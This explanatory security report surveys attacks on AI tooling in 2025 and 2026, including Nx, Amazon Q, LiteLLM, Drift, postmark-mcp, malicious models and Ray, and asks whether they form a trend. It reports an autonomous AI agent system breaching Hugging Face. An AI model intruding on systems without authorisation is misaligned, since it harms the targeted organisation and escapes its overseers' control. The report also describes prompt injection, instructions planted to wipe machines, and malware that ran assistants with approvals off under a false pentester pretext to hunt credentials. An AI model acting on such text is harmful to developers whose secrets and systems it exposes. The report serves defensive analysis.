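# Attacks on AI tooling in 2025 and 2026, and whether they form a trend

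## What counts as an attack on AI tooling

AI tooling is the software that people use to build, run or connect AI systems. It includes coding assistants, AI agents (language models that can act, for example by running commands or sending messages), the add-ons that extend them, and the servers and repositories that hold the models. Much of it is only a few years old. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, observes that individuals and small teams with limited security expertise often run this software, and that it is frequently connected directly to untrusted networks.

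In 2025 and 2026 attackers repeatedly compromised AI tooling, often to steal credentials, meaning the keys, tokens and passwords that give a person or program access to a service. It is less clear whether this is new. Attackers may choose AI tooling because of something particular to AI, or because they attack any software that is new, popular and full of keys, which currently describes AI software. Both explanations predict many of the same incidents, so a list of incidents does little to distinguish between them until it is clear which incidents count as attacks on AI tooling.

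### Four meanings of "AI-related"

An incident report that mentions AI may describe any of four situations:

- AI is the target. In March 2026 attackers put credential-stealing code into releases of LiteLLM, a library that passes requests to many AI providers, as PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recounts.
- AI is the lure. Duncan (2026), in *Possible ACR Stealer From Page Impersonating Claude*, followed a fake download page for Anthropic's assistant and got malware that steals information.
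- AI is a tool that the malware borrows. In August 2025 malicious code in Nx, a build system for programmers, used AI assistants already on victims' machines to look for secrets, according to Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*.
- AI is the attacker's own weapon. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, which Google's analysts believe an AI model helped to find and write.

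An attack that only uses AI as a weapon is not an attack on AI tooling. The flaw in Google's example was in a web-based system administration tool, and the victims would have been whoever ran it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) similarly excludes the use of AI to write malware or automate phishing.

The exception is a case where an AI product is also the victim. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, first reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out an intrusion from start to finish. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models were behind the breach. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The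 incident counts as an attack on AI tooling, but an intrusion with no criminal behind it is poor evidence about what criminals choose to attack.

Fake AI tools used as lures are also weak evidence that attackers are targeting AI tooling, because any product in the news would presumably work as well. Trend Micro, a security company, traced one group that had been distributing malware through fake AI tools since at least February 2026. When the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked on March 31, the group used its existing infrastructure to offer fake copies within 24 hours. But a campaign can use AI tools as a lure and also target them. *Fake Claude Code, Real Malware* (Vincent and Rousseau, 2026) describes a campaign across 88 domains whose malware also took API keys from the coding assistants Cline and Continue.dev. That malware is stronger evidence than the lure, because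 someone wrote code specifically to steal AI credentials.

The Nx case is also hard to classify, because Nx is not AI software and the malicious versions that appeared on August 26, 2025 sought cryptocurrency wallets and developer tokens, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025). It still counts as an attack on AI tooling because it used victims' own AI tools against them, even though it gained access by ordinary means. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* relates this technique to "living off the land", an older practice in which attackers use trusted programs already on a machine.

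### One developer's laptop

Suppose a developer is building a customer-support chatbot on a laptop. The home folder holds SSH keys, which give access to the company's servers, along with tokens for GitHub, where the code is stored, and for publishing packages. A file named `.env` in the project contains an API key for an AI provider and the password to a test database. This is an ordinary setup, and the Nx malware collected a similar set of data, which Socket lists as GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys, `.env` secrets and wallet files.

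The chatbot relies on packages of other people's code, which the developer gets from a package registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Packages depend on other packages, so a single command can bring in code from many strangers. Until recently, npm also ran every package's install script by default. This is code that runs on the laptop during installation, before the developer has used the package. Very few packages need an install script, as the essay *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) points out, and most of those that do compile components in C or C++.

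In July 2026, GitHub, which runs npm, released a version that no longer runs dependencies' install scripts by default (*npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). Socket said that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 had run at install time. So most npm attacks of that period relied on a default that the new version changed.

When the developer finishes a change, an automated system called a build pipeline tests, packages and publishes the software. The pipeline usually runs on another company's servers and cannot read files on the developer's laptop. But it often holds the credential for publishing new versions, and an attacker who gets that credential can send a malicious release to everyone who uses the package. This is the classic supply chain attack, which reaches victims through software or a service they already trust. Python's package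 registry partly addresses this risk with Trusted Publishing, which gives the pipeline short-lived credentials instead of a permanent token.

The developer installs extensions from a marketplace into a code editor. According to Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security*, an extension has the same permissions as the editor, so it can read and write files, make network requests and start other programs.

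The coding agent is the first item here that is specific to AI. It is an AI agent that writes and runs code, typically under the developer's own account. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions* warns that agents running locally through GitLab's extensions have no container separating them from the rest of the system. Developers can restrict an agent, but the restrictions have gaps. Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* states that the editor's manual approval does not prompt for every action, and that its sandbox covers supported processes but not every tool.

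To let the agent query the test database, the developer adds an MCP server, a program that connects agents to a tool or data source through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The server lists its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of its inputs. Like any code, the server can have bugs, but the descriptions create a more unusual risk. Yang and colleagues explain that the model reads them as trusted context, so whoever writes a description can use it to steer the agent.

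That is a form of prompt injection, in which someone puts text where an AI system will read it, such as in a web page or a bug report, and words it so that the system treats it as an instruction.

Two other things on the laptop are meant to give the agent instructions. A skill is an installable bundle of instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular task. An agent configuration file sits in a project or home folder and contains standing instructions for the agent or commands to run automatically. The developer may not have written that file, since it can arrive with a project copied from someone else.

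If the company uses several AI providers, it may also run an AI gateway such as LiteLLM, which routes requests to all of them and so needs a key for each. The credentials within reach of each part are roughly these:

| Part | Credentials within reach |
|---|---|
| Package with an install script | Whatever the developer's account can read: SSH keys, GitHub and npm tokens, the `.env` file |
| Editor extension | The same files |
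| Coding agent | The same files, less whatever a sandbox or permission rule blocks, plus the agent's own login |
| MCP server | The database password, plus the same files if the server runs on the laptop without a sandbox |
| Skill or agent configuration file | Whatever the agent can reach |
| AI gateway | The keys to every AI provider the company uses |
| Build pipeline | Publishing tokens and cloud keys stored in the pipeline |

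Several rows are nearly identical because most programs on a laptop run with the developer's own permissions. An attacker who wants SSH keys has no obvious reason to go through the agent when an ordinary package would work as well. The gateway is different because it collects AI keys in one place.

### Flaws, demonstrations, attacks and losses

News about AI security often confuses vulnerabilities with attacks. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, but it can exist without anyone ever using it. The Eclipse Foundation's *Remote Code Execution via AI Agent-Mode workspace-escape file write*, a bug report on the code editor Theia, describes a serious one. The editor's agent did not check that the files it changed were inside the project, so instructions hidden in a document could lead it to alter a file elsewhere that the computer would later run.

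A demonstration shows that an attack works on systems where the researchers have permission to try it. Chu's survey of 116 papers includes MINJA, in which researchers planted entries in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries, with an injection success rate of 98.2%. That rate measures how well the technique performs, not whether any criminal has used it. Even Chu doesn't always keep demonstrations and real attacks separate. The introduction describes three "production incidents" in terms of what a crafted document, a compromised sub-agent and a malicious MCP server *can* do, without giving a date or a named victim for any of them. Chu also acknowledges that the search method systematically left out vendor advisories and security-conference talks, which limits the survey's use as a record of what attackers have done.

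The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, has a workable definition of exploitation in the wild. Its *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts count, including those against a honeypot, a decoy that defenders set up to attract attackers. Scanning, security research and proof-of-concept code do not count.

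CISA's catalogue can miss attacks, though. It lists only flaws that have an official vulnerability number and a clear remedy, and a malicious package need not exploit any flaw in the product it impersonates or replaces. Vulnerability lists can also mix attacks in with flaws. GitLab's advisory database lists the malicious Nx release as CVE-2025-10894, so a count of "vulnerabilities in developer tools" may include an attack that has already happened.

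Harm is what the victim lost, such as data, money or computing time. Exploitation doesn't prove harm, because a thief may copy a key and never use it, or the owner may cancel the key before the thief does.

### Torchtriton, Ray and Ultralytics

Attackers were already targeting AI software before 2025. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, distributed its nightly test versions through its own package index, and those versions needed a package named torchtriton. In December 2022 someone uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name. Python's installer gave PyPI precedence, so people who installed the nightly version on Linux between December 25 and 30 got the attacker's package instead. Security researchers call this kind of attack dependency confusion.

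The malicious program collected environment variables (where developers often keep API keys), SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the home folder. It sent them out through encrypted DNS queries (DNS is the system computers use to look up internet addresses). PyTorch noted that the malicious program ran only when other code explicitly imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so installations would outnumber victims. PyTorch renamed its dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent the same attack from happening again.

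Wiz's *PyTorch-nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) records that the uploader later claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data. If that is true, the uploader may have considered the incident a demonstration. But the code ran on strangers' machines without their permission and took their files, so it makes more sense to class the incident as exploitation, whatever the motive.

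Ray, a framework that spreads AI workloads across many machines, accepted jobs over the network without checking who had sent them, so the attacks on it needed no malicious package. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, considered this a design feature and told operators to keep Ray inside a protected network, but many left it open to the internet. Many security scanners ignored the behaviour because Anyscale disputed that it was a vulnerability.

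In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had compromised thousands of exposed Ray servers, with signs of activity going back to September 2023. Its report, *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, documents cryptocurrency miners on the machines and commands that had read out password hashes. The researchers also found keys for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack. The attackers could have used those keys, but Oligo does not show that they did. Oligo's figure of almost a billion dollars is an estimate of the value of the possibly compromised computing power, not of anyone's losses.

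Oligo argues that attackers wanted these machines partly for their graphics processors, which were expensive and hard to get. That is a reason to seek out AI infrastructure, although the attackers used the processors to mine cryptocurrency, and the AI software was incidental to that purpose. Ray has remained a target. In August 2026 CISA listed a second flaw in it as exploited and gave federal agencies three days to act, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*.

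In the third case, in December 2024, an attacker tampered with the build pipeline cache of Ultralytics, a popular Python library for image recognition. This put malicious code into version 8.3.41 after the source review stage. ReversingLabs recounts that the maintainers published 8.3.42 as a fix, but it contained the same code, and only 8.3.43 was clean. Two days later the attacker released two more malicious versions, using an old publishing token that the project had never revoked.

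PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) distinguishes the two rounds because only the earlier releases carried signed records of how the pipeline had built them. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the malicious packages were available for more than 12 hours. The attacker ran a cryptocurrency miner, but could have run almost anything on the machines of people who work with AI.

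### Distinct, recurring, trend

People who call attacks on AI tooling a new threat may mean different things, and evidence for one claim may not support another.

An attack on AI tooling is *distinct* if at least one of its steps fails the replacement test, meaning that the step would not work if the AI product were swapped for an ordinary program with the same permissions and keys. Uploading an impostor package to PyPI passes the test, because it works against any Python library whose users install it in the same way. Planting a malicious instruction in a web page fails, because an ordinary program cannot follow instructions written in prose. The other steps of a distinct attack may be entirely familiar. Google Threat Intelligence Group found in May 2026 that attackers were mostly targeting AI components with "traditional supply chain tactics". The test concerns only the method of attack,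 since an attacker may choose a Ray cluster for its processors and still break into it the same way as any unprotected server.

Attacks are *recurring* if several independent actors carry them out. A series of incidents may be the work of one group. TeamPCP, for example, claimed responsibility for the LiteLLM compromise in March 2026 and for others that hit security tools. Ray is a better example of recurrence, because *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) attributes a second campaign against the same unpatched behaviour to entirely new attackers. It also reports that rival groups shut down one another's miners on compromised machines.

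Attacks on AI tooling form a *trend* if their share of all attacks rises by more than the growth of AI software would explain. This claim needs the most evidence, and raw counts cannot establish it. When Oligo first looked at Ray, it saw a few thousand servers exposed to the internet. By November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000, some of them honeypots. With so many more servers exposed, attacks on Ray could have multiplied without attackers becoming more interested in AI.

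## 2025: lookalike packages, a tampered assistant and malware that used the victim's own AI

### Malicious models and DeepSeek's name

The first cases of 2025 were small, and the earliest may have had no victims. On January 20, ReversingLabs told Hugging Face that two models on its platform contained malicious code, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours.

Many developers share models as Pickle files, a format that comes with Python. A Pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include calls to Python functions. Whoever makes the file can therefore run code on the computer that loads it. Hugging Face's documentation warns about this in detail, but people still use Pickle because it is convenient.

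Hugging Face checks uploads with a scanner called Picklescan, which looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones, but it did not flag these two models. PyTorch normally packs its model files as ZIP archives, whereas these were 7z archives, and ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why the scanner missed them. The Pickle files inside were also broken. Each began with the malicious instructions, and a fault shortly after them stopped the rest of the file from loading.

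To test whether the fault mattered, the researchers built a harmless Pickle file that wrote some text to disk, then made a copy with one stray byte just before the end. Picklescan flagged the intact file. On the damaged copy, it returned an error and missed the dangerous function, because it checked that a file was valid before scanning it. Python runs each instruction as it reads it, so the text was already on the disk when loading failed. Hugging Face has since changed Picklescan to catch threats in broken files.

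The code in the two models would have connected a victim's machine to a fixed internet address and let whoever controlled that address run commands. But ReversingLabs reported no victims, and they seem unlikely because PyTorch's standard loading function can't open 7z files and the models did not imitate popular ones. The researchers thought the models looked like a trial of a new technique. The incident doesn't meet CISA's definition of exploitation because there is no evidence that the code ran on anyone's machine.

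The technique also passes the replacement test, since any Python program that loads a stranger's Pickle file has the same weakness. The habit of loading strangers' files is more particular to AI, and model-sharing platforms exist for that purpose.

Nine days later, on January 29, someone used the name of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that was in the news around the world that week, as a lure. An account that had been inactive since June 2023 uploaded two packages to PyPI, deepseeek (with an extra "e") and deepseekai. The security company Positive Technologies spotted them and published a timeline in *Malicious packages deepseeek and deepseekai published in Python Package Index*. PyPI blocked installation of both at 16:21 UTC, when deepseeek had been available for 29 minutes and deepseekai for 8.

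The packages copied the user's environment variables and some details about the computer, but only if the user ran the command that came with the package, not just by being installed. PyPI recorded 222 downloads, but there must have been fewer victims, because only 18 of those downloads came through pip, Python's usual installer. Browsers, scripts and other tools accounted for 186, and a program that copies the registry to mirror sites accounted for the other 18. Positive Technologies called the attack relatively harmless, though it thought there could have been many more victims if the packages had stayed up longer.

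AI was the lure in this attack, not the target. The code took every environment variable, as the torchtriton package had done in 2022. Those variables may include keys for AI providers, but the code did not single them out. The company also thought that the author had used an AI assistant to write the script, because it contained the explanatory comments that assistants typically add. If so, AI was also one of the attacker's tools.

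### Cursor and Langflow

Attacks on users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, targeted AI tooling more directly. In May Socket described three npm packages that offered cheap access to Cursor's AI features. On a Mac, their code stole the user's Cursor login, downloaded more code, replaced one of the editor's program files with an altered copy and turned off automatic updates so that a new version would not undo the change. Developers had downloaded the packages more than 3,200 times.

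In this case AI was both the lure and the target. The offer would appeal only to someone who wanted to pay less for AI, and the attacker gained control of that person's code editor. But overwriting a file in an installed program is an old technique that would work on any editor with files the user's account can change.

A more costly theft had less to do with AI. In June a Russian blockchain developer lost about $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake extension in Cursor. The extension was presented as a tool for highlighting code in Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, but it downloaded software that gave the attackers control of the computer. The security company Kaspersky investigated and found that the fake had ranked above the genuine extension in search results on Open VSX, the independent extension marketplace that Cursor relied on. The thieves used a Solidity tool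 as bait to steal cryptocurrency, and Cursor was involved because of where it got its extensions, not because of its AI.

Langflow, an open-source program for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen, had a flaw that attackers could exploit without tricking anyone. Some of the blocks contain Python code, and Langflow checked such code for errors at a web address that accepted it without a login from anyone who could reach the server. The check was not meant to run the code, but it had Python define each function, and Python evaluates some parts of a function, such as the default values of its inputs, when defining it. An attacker could put commands in those parts.

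Langflow's developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-3248, in version 1.3.0. On May 5 CISA added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. In June Trend Micro described attackers using it to install Flodrix, malware that makes infected servers flood websites with traffic.

The attackers targeted AI software, but their use for it wasn't specific to AI. Any server can send junk traffic, and missing logins are common in all kinds of web software. Langflow resembles Ray in this respect.

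### July: an instruction to delete everything

The attack on Amazon's coding assistant was different because the attacker appears to have chosen the assistant out of dislike for it. The assistant, Amazon Q Developer, is made by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Its extension for Visual Studio Code is open source, so anyone can propose a change to the code, known as a pull request, on GitHub. Someone on the project normally has to approve a pull request before it becomes part of the software.

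AWS used its build service, CodeBuild, to test proposed code changes automatically. Testing a change means running it, so a stranger's code could run on a machine that also held the token CodeBuild used to connect to GitHub. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed AWS that such code could read the token from the machine's memory. While investigating their report, AWS (2025) found that someone had already used the technique to take the token for two of its projects, one of which contained the Amazon Q extension.

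AWS had given the stolen token more permission than it needed, as the company acknowledged in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The attacker could therefore add code directly, and AWS's release process then included it automatically. The theft of a read-only token would have mattered little, because the code was public.

Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses public GitHub records to show roughly what happened. On the morning of July 13 (UTC), an account named lkmanka58 posted an insulting complaint that called Amazon Q deceptive. That evening the same account put malicious text into a file that looked like a backup. Twenty minutes later it changed the script that packages the extension, so that the script would fetch this file and use it in place of one of the extension's real files. The substitution happened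 only when AWS built a version for release, which kept it out of tests. The attacker copied the description of the change word for word from another developer's work.

AWS released version 1.84.0, with the altered script, on July 17. It removed the script the next day. Three people reviewed that change, which Zenity Labs noticed was unusual for the project. Version 1.85.0 followed a few hours later, so the tampered version was the latest for about 31 hours. AWS published its security bulletin on the evening of July 23, about eleven hours after the news site 404 Media broke the story.

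404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported that the text instructed an AI agent to return the computer to a near-factory state and delete files and cloud resources. The extension was supposed to start the command-line version of Amazon Q with approval requests turned off, then pass it the text. This differs slightly from ordinary prompt injection because the attacker's code would have given the order directly, much as a user does.

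None of this happened, because the planted code contained a syntax error, a mistake in its form that prevents a computer from running it. AWS concluded that no customer's system had changed. Johnivan (2025), in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, mentions speculation that a working version might have put a million developers at risk. That number seems too high for this attack, which could have harmed only people who received the update during those 31 hours and had the command-line assistant installed, and only if the assistant followed the planted instructions.

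The hacker told 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's AI "security theater" and could have done much more damage. The second claim is credible, because someone able to add code to a release could have added code that worked. The error may have been deliberate, though AWS described it only as an error.

The hacker's claim that a pull request in late June brought them administrator credentials is harder to confirm. Zenity Labs searched the public records for that month and found no activity by lkmanka58 in the project. AWS's explanation of the stolen token makes the claim more plausible, since a pull request from another account would also have worked. Zenity Labs also could not tell whether a second account, whose work lkmanka58 had twice built on, belonged to an innocent developer. The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* describes the attacker as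 apparently Turkish-speaking, which fits a complaint about coding agents that lkmanka58 posted in Turkish on July 21.

Under the replacement test, the theft of the token and the tampering with the release are ordinary, because they would have worked equally well against an extension that changes the editor's colours. The last step fails the test, because only a language model can act on a request in English to clean up a computer. So the attack counts as distinct, but in a weak sense. The attacker could already run any code on users' machines, and an ordinary command to delete files would have been simpler and more reliable. Using the AI only helped the attacker make a point about AI.

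That motive is unusual, and it makes Amazon Q the clearest case in 2025 of someone attacking an AI product because it was an AI product. But the attacker had a grievance, so the case provides little evidence of what thieves will do.

### August: how the attacker got into Nx

Six weeks after the tampered version of Amazon Q came out, malware reached large numbers of developers' machines through Nx, a build system with about six million installs a week. The malware started the AI assistants it found on those machines.

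On August 21, Nx's developers added an automatic check on the titles of pull requests. The check inserted each title into a command without removing text that could itself run as a command. A security researcher, Adnan Khan, wrote publicly about the flaw that same evening, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*. The developers tried to undo the change the next day, but a vulnerable copy remained accessible, and the attacker used it on August 24.

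Strumpflohner, in Nx's postmortem *S1ngularity - What Happened, How We Responded, What We Learned*, explains how a badly handled title led to control of the packages:

1. The attacker opened a pull request with commands in its title, and the check ran them. Nx had set up the check to run with the project's own permissions, not the limited ones that GitHub gives to strangers.
2. The commands took a GitHub token that could change the project as well as read it. GitHub had stopped granting that much access by default in February 2023, but only for new projects, and Nx's was older.
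3. With this token the attacker made a separate copy of the code, replaced one of its scripts, and started Nx's publishing pipeline on the copy. Nx had enabled a feature that let people start the pipeline by hand, and the same feature let a program start it remotely.
4. The pipeline held the token for publishing to npm. The attacker's script sent that token out, and the attacker deleted the copy and the records of the run.
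5. On August 26 the attacker used the npm token to publish malicious versions of several Nx packages.

The malicious versions lacked the signed record that Nx's pipeline normally attaches, which is how the developers knew the packages had come from outside that pipeline. But npm lets people install packages without such a record, and the malicious versions stayed up for four hours. Afterwards Nx switched to npm's version of Trusted Publishing, and it now requires a person to approve each release.

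AI played no part in the break-in. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* groups it with the compromises of Ultralytics and tj-actions (a set of add-ons for GitHub's build pipelines) as examples of attackers turning small mistakes in pipeline settings into large supply chain attacks.

### What the malware asked the assistants to do

When a developer installed one of the malicious versions, a script collected environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens. If GitHub's command-line program was installed and logged in, the script created a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded the data there. Wiz believes the attacker chose this method to avoid running a server that investigators might trace. Because the repositories were public, anyone who noticed them could download the stolen data. The script also added a shutdown command to the files that run whenever a user opens a terminal,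 so opening one would try to shut down the computer.

The script also checked for the command-line versions of three AI assistants: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. It started each one it found with approval requests switched off, and prompted it to search the computer and save a list of files worth stealing. The script itself would then upload those files.

The attacker changed the request as the attack went on, and Wiz found three versions. The first listed many folders and file names to search for, many of them related to cryptocurrency wallets. In the second, the attacker told the assistant that it was an authorised penetration tester, someone a company hires to find weaknesses by attacking it. The third dropped this pretext and described an ordinary search for configuration files. Mentioning penetration testing seems to have been a mistake, because the assistants refused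 more often when the request included it.

Two companies analysed the leaked data separately, and GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Inside the Credential Leak* (2025) gives somewhat different figures from Wiz:

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of the first leak | Over 1,700 users | 1,346 repositories, of which 1,079 contained a secret |
| Distinct secrets in it | Over 2,000 | 2,349 |
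| Victims with an AI assistant installed | About 50% | 33% |
| How often the AI search worked | Under a quarter of cases | 95 of 366 systems |
| Private repositories later made public | Over 6,700 | 10,767 |

The two success rates look alike but measure different things. GitGuardian counted the systems on which an assistant wrote the list the malware asked for, while Wiz counted the cases in which the AI step got data out. Both figures leave out machines where the malware ran but could not upload anything because GitHub's program was missing, and nobody knows how many there were.

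Refusals explain only part of the low rate, although GitGuardian attributed it largely to them. Some assistants did say outright that they would not help to harvest credentials. Wiz found that Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini a smaller share. Almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts failed because Gemini by default could not look outside the folder it was working in. Some users had run out of credit or had never finished setting up the assistant. Claude's option for skipping approvals needed the user's approval the first time it was used. In many other cases the assistant searched only Nx's own folder and listed 14 or 15 harmless Nx files.

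The assistants' contribution to the theft was therefore small. In the cases Wiz could examine, the malware uploaded more than 20,000 files that the assistants had listed, and these contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets. The ordinary part of the script accounts for nearly all of the other 2,000 or so. Most of the secrets in the listed files were for AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz saw no successful cryptocurrency theft, although the earliest version of the request focused on wallets.

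The worst damage came later and did not involve the assistants. On August 28 someone used the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 still worked. Wiz counted at least 480 affected accounts, two thirds of them belonging to organisations, and one organisation had more than 700 repositories exposed. Another leak began on August 31, exposing over 500 repositories from a single organisation.

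This was possible because few people had revoked their tokens. On the morning of August 28, more than a day after GitHub had taken down the first batch of repositories, almost 90% of the GitHub tokens in them still worked. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. When Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations about the leak, the vast majority said they hadn't known they were affected.

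### Was the AI step worth the trouble?

StepSecurity, a company that protects build pipelines, called Nx the first known case of malware using developers' AI command-line tools. That is right if it means malware that worked, because the code in the Amazon Q extension was also supposed to start an AI assistant with approvals turned off. The Nx malware started the same assistant in much the same way. The Nx attacker may have borrowed the idea from July's news reports or thought of it independently, since both attacks used options that Amazon Q offered to everyone.

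It is not obvious why the attacker used an AI assistant. Any search program can look for files with "wallet" in the name, so the earliest request didn't need a language model. Later requests were for files that were potentially interesting or settings that seemed important, and a model is better suited to that sort of judgement. Wiz suggests that AI made the malware more flexible, and that its novelty might have helped it avoid detection. Security software that recognises a known credential stealer may not react when a trusted assistant reads through a developer's files, as it normally does. But the method is unreliable, because each assistant has to be installed, configured and paid for, and must not refuse the request.

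Still, an attacker who already has code on a machine loses little by asking the victim's AI tool to search for files. A search that works a quarter of the time may find files that the rest of the script would miss, and if it fails, the script can still upload the tokens. The failures of August 2025 also depended on the settings and safeguards in place that month. The attacker reworded the request twice during an attack that lasted only hours.

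In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a credential stealer it called QUIETVAULT, which is almost certainly the Nx malware. It was written in JavaScript, targeted GitHub and npm tokens, and sent them out by creating a public GitHub repository. It also used a prompt and AI command-line tools already on the machine to look for more secrets. The Nx malware had all of these features. QUIETVAULT should not count as a second incident unless there is evidence that someone used it elsewhere.

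### Salesloft Drift

On the day the malicious Nx packages appeared, Google warned of a larger recent theft involving Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift belongs to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. To pass on information from its chats, Drift needs access to a company's other systems, such as the customer records that many companies keep with Salesforce. Each company therefore gives Drift a token that lets it use those records without a password.

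Between August 8 and at least August 18, an attacker whom Google tracks as UNC6395 used the stolen tokens to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys that employees had pasted into support requests and notes. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. They included security companies such as Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. Salesloft later said that the attacker had been inside its GitHub account between March and June, and had then reached Drift's cloud systems, where the tokens were.

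This incident passes the replacement test at every step, although it is one of the largest of 2025 to involve an AI product and lists of attacks on AI often include it. Nobody tricked the chat agent or used a language model to get at the data. If Drift had been an online calendar with the same tokens in the same place, the attacker could have broken in, taken the tokens and copied the records in the same way.

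The simplest explanation of the Drift theft is that the attacker wanted Salesforce data and found a supplier whose tokens gave access to a great deal of it. An agent is more useful the more systems it can reach, so companies that sell agents may accumulate unusually good collections of tokens. If so, the growth of AI will produce more targets like Drift, even if attackers have no interest in AI. But plenty of other business software holds tokens of this kind. In November Salesforce cut off the connection to Gainsight, which makes software for managing existing customers, not a chat agent, after attackers had apparently used the connection to reach customers' data.

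### September: the email server that made copies

The postmark-mcp incident is closer to AI tooling in the strict sense, because the product existed only to serve AI agents. Postmark sends email, such as receipts and password resets, for other companies' software. It had written an MCP server so that agents could send email through its service. Someone copied the code and published a nearly identical package on npm as postmark-mcp.

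According to JFrog's *From Shai-Hulud to LiteLLM* (2026), the copy worked properly for fifteen versions. Version 1.0.16, released in September, included a new line of code that added a hidden recipient to every email. The attacker received a copy of whatever an agent sent, and the intended recipient saw nothing unusual. Anyone who had inspected an earlier version before adopting the package would have found it harmless, and would still have been caught by the update.

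The number of people affected is uncertain. JFrog writes that developers trusted the server in hundreds of workflows. Koi Security, which discovered the extra line, had estimated about 300 organisations by assuming that a fifth of some 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. That is a guess, and the DeepSeek packages show that few downloads may come from a person installing something.

JFrog called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server in the wild, and pointed out that such servers run with broad permissions and can influence everything an agent does. A malicious server could do that through its tool descriptions, for example, but postmark-mcp only added an extra recipient to the emails that agents asked it to send. The same line of code would have worked in any email library used by an ordinary program, so the attack passes the replacement test even though its victims were all users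 of AI agents.

The incident does show that attackers had begun to publish in this new category of software soon after it became popular. JFrog's explanation, written in March 2026, was that attackers turned to agents because better controls had made it harder to poison developers' environments. The events of 2025 don't support this very well, because ordinary packages were still an easy way in. Attackers had poisoned Nx only weeks earlier, and a worm called Shai-Hulud spread from one npm package to another in the same month as postmark-mcp. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) counted more than 500 compromised packages across three incidents in late summer and autumn. JFrog also sells a registry for approved MCP servers, so it has an interest in treating them as a separate problem.

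### Opinions at the end of the year

By late 2025 security researchers broadly agreed on what had happened but disagreed about which part was important. Those who focused on how attackers got in saw a continuation of older problems. Wiz drew a lesson about GitHub settings from the Nx attack. In October Datadog Security Labs discussed the Nx attack as one of several on npm, and attributed the surge to attackers' continuing interest in the software supply chain.

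Commentators who focused on what the malware did after it got in tended to see something new. StepSecurity wrote of a "new frontier in supply chain attacks". A third of compromised machines had an AI assistant, which GitGuardian took as confirmation that the attackers had been "prescient" in targeting such tools. It does confirm that the assistants were there to use, but by GitGuardian's own figures the search rarely worked, which makes the attackers look less far-sighted. In July, 404 Media had already written that hackers were increasingly targeting AI-powered tools.

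Google Threat Intelligence Group made the most ambitious claim in November, when it announced that attackers' use of AI had entered a "new operational phase". Its evidence was five pieces of malware. Two were experiments, including one designed to rewrite its own code using Gemini, which could not yet harm anyone. Google had seen the other three in real operations. PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian government hackers used against Ukraine, used a model hosted on Hugging Face to generate its commands, probably accessing it with stolen tokens. FRUITSHELL gave attackers remote control of a machine and contained text intended to mislead security products that use language models. QUIETVAULT was the credential stealer that matches the Nx malware.

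Most of this involves attackers using AI, not attacking AI tooling. FRUITSHELL's hidden text comes close to such an attack, because it was aimed at a defender's AI and would be meaningless to an ordinary virus scanner. But only QUIETVAULT used its victims' own AI assistants. Google called the use of language models by running malware "still nascent" and expected it to increase.

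## January and February 2026: malicious agent skills and the Cline release

By early February 2026, OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, had become popular enough to attract criminals. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, first named it Clawdbot and then, briefly, Moltbot. The agent can run shell commands, change files and make network requests, and many users connect it to their email, calendars and messaging apps. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, warned in *From Automation to Infection* (2026) that an attack on OpenClaw could reach nearly everything on the computer unless the user ran the agent in a sandbox.

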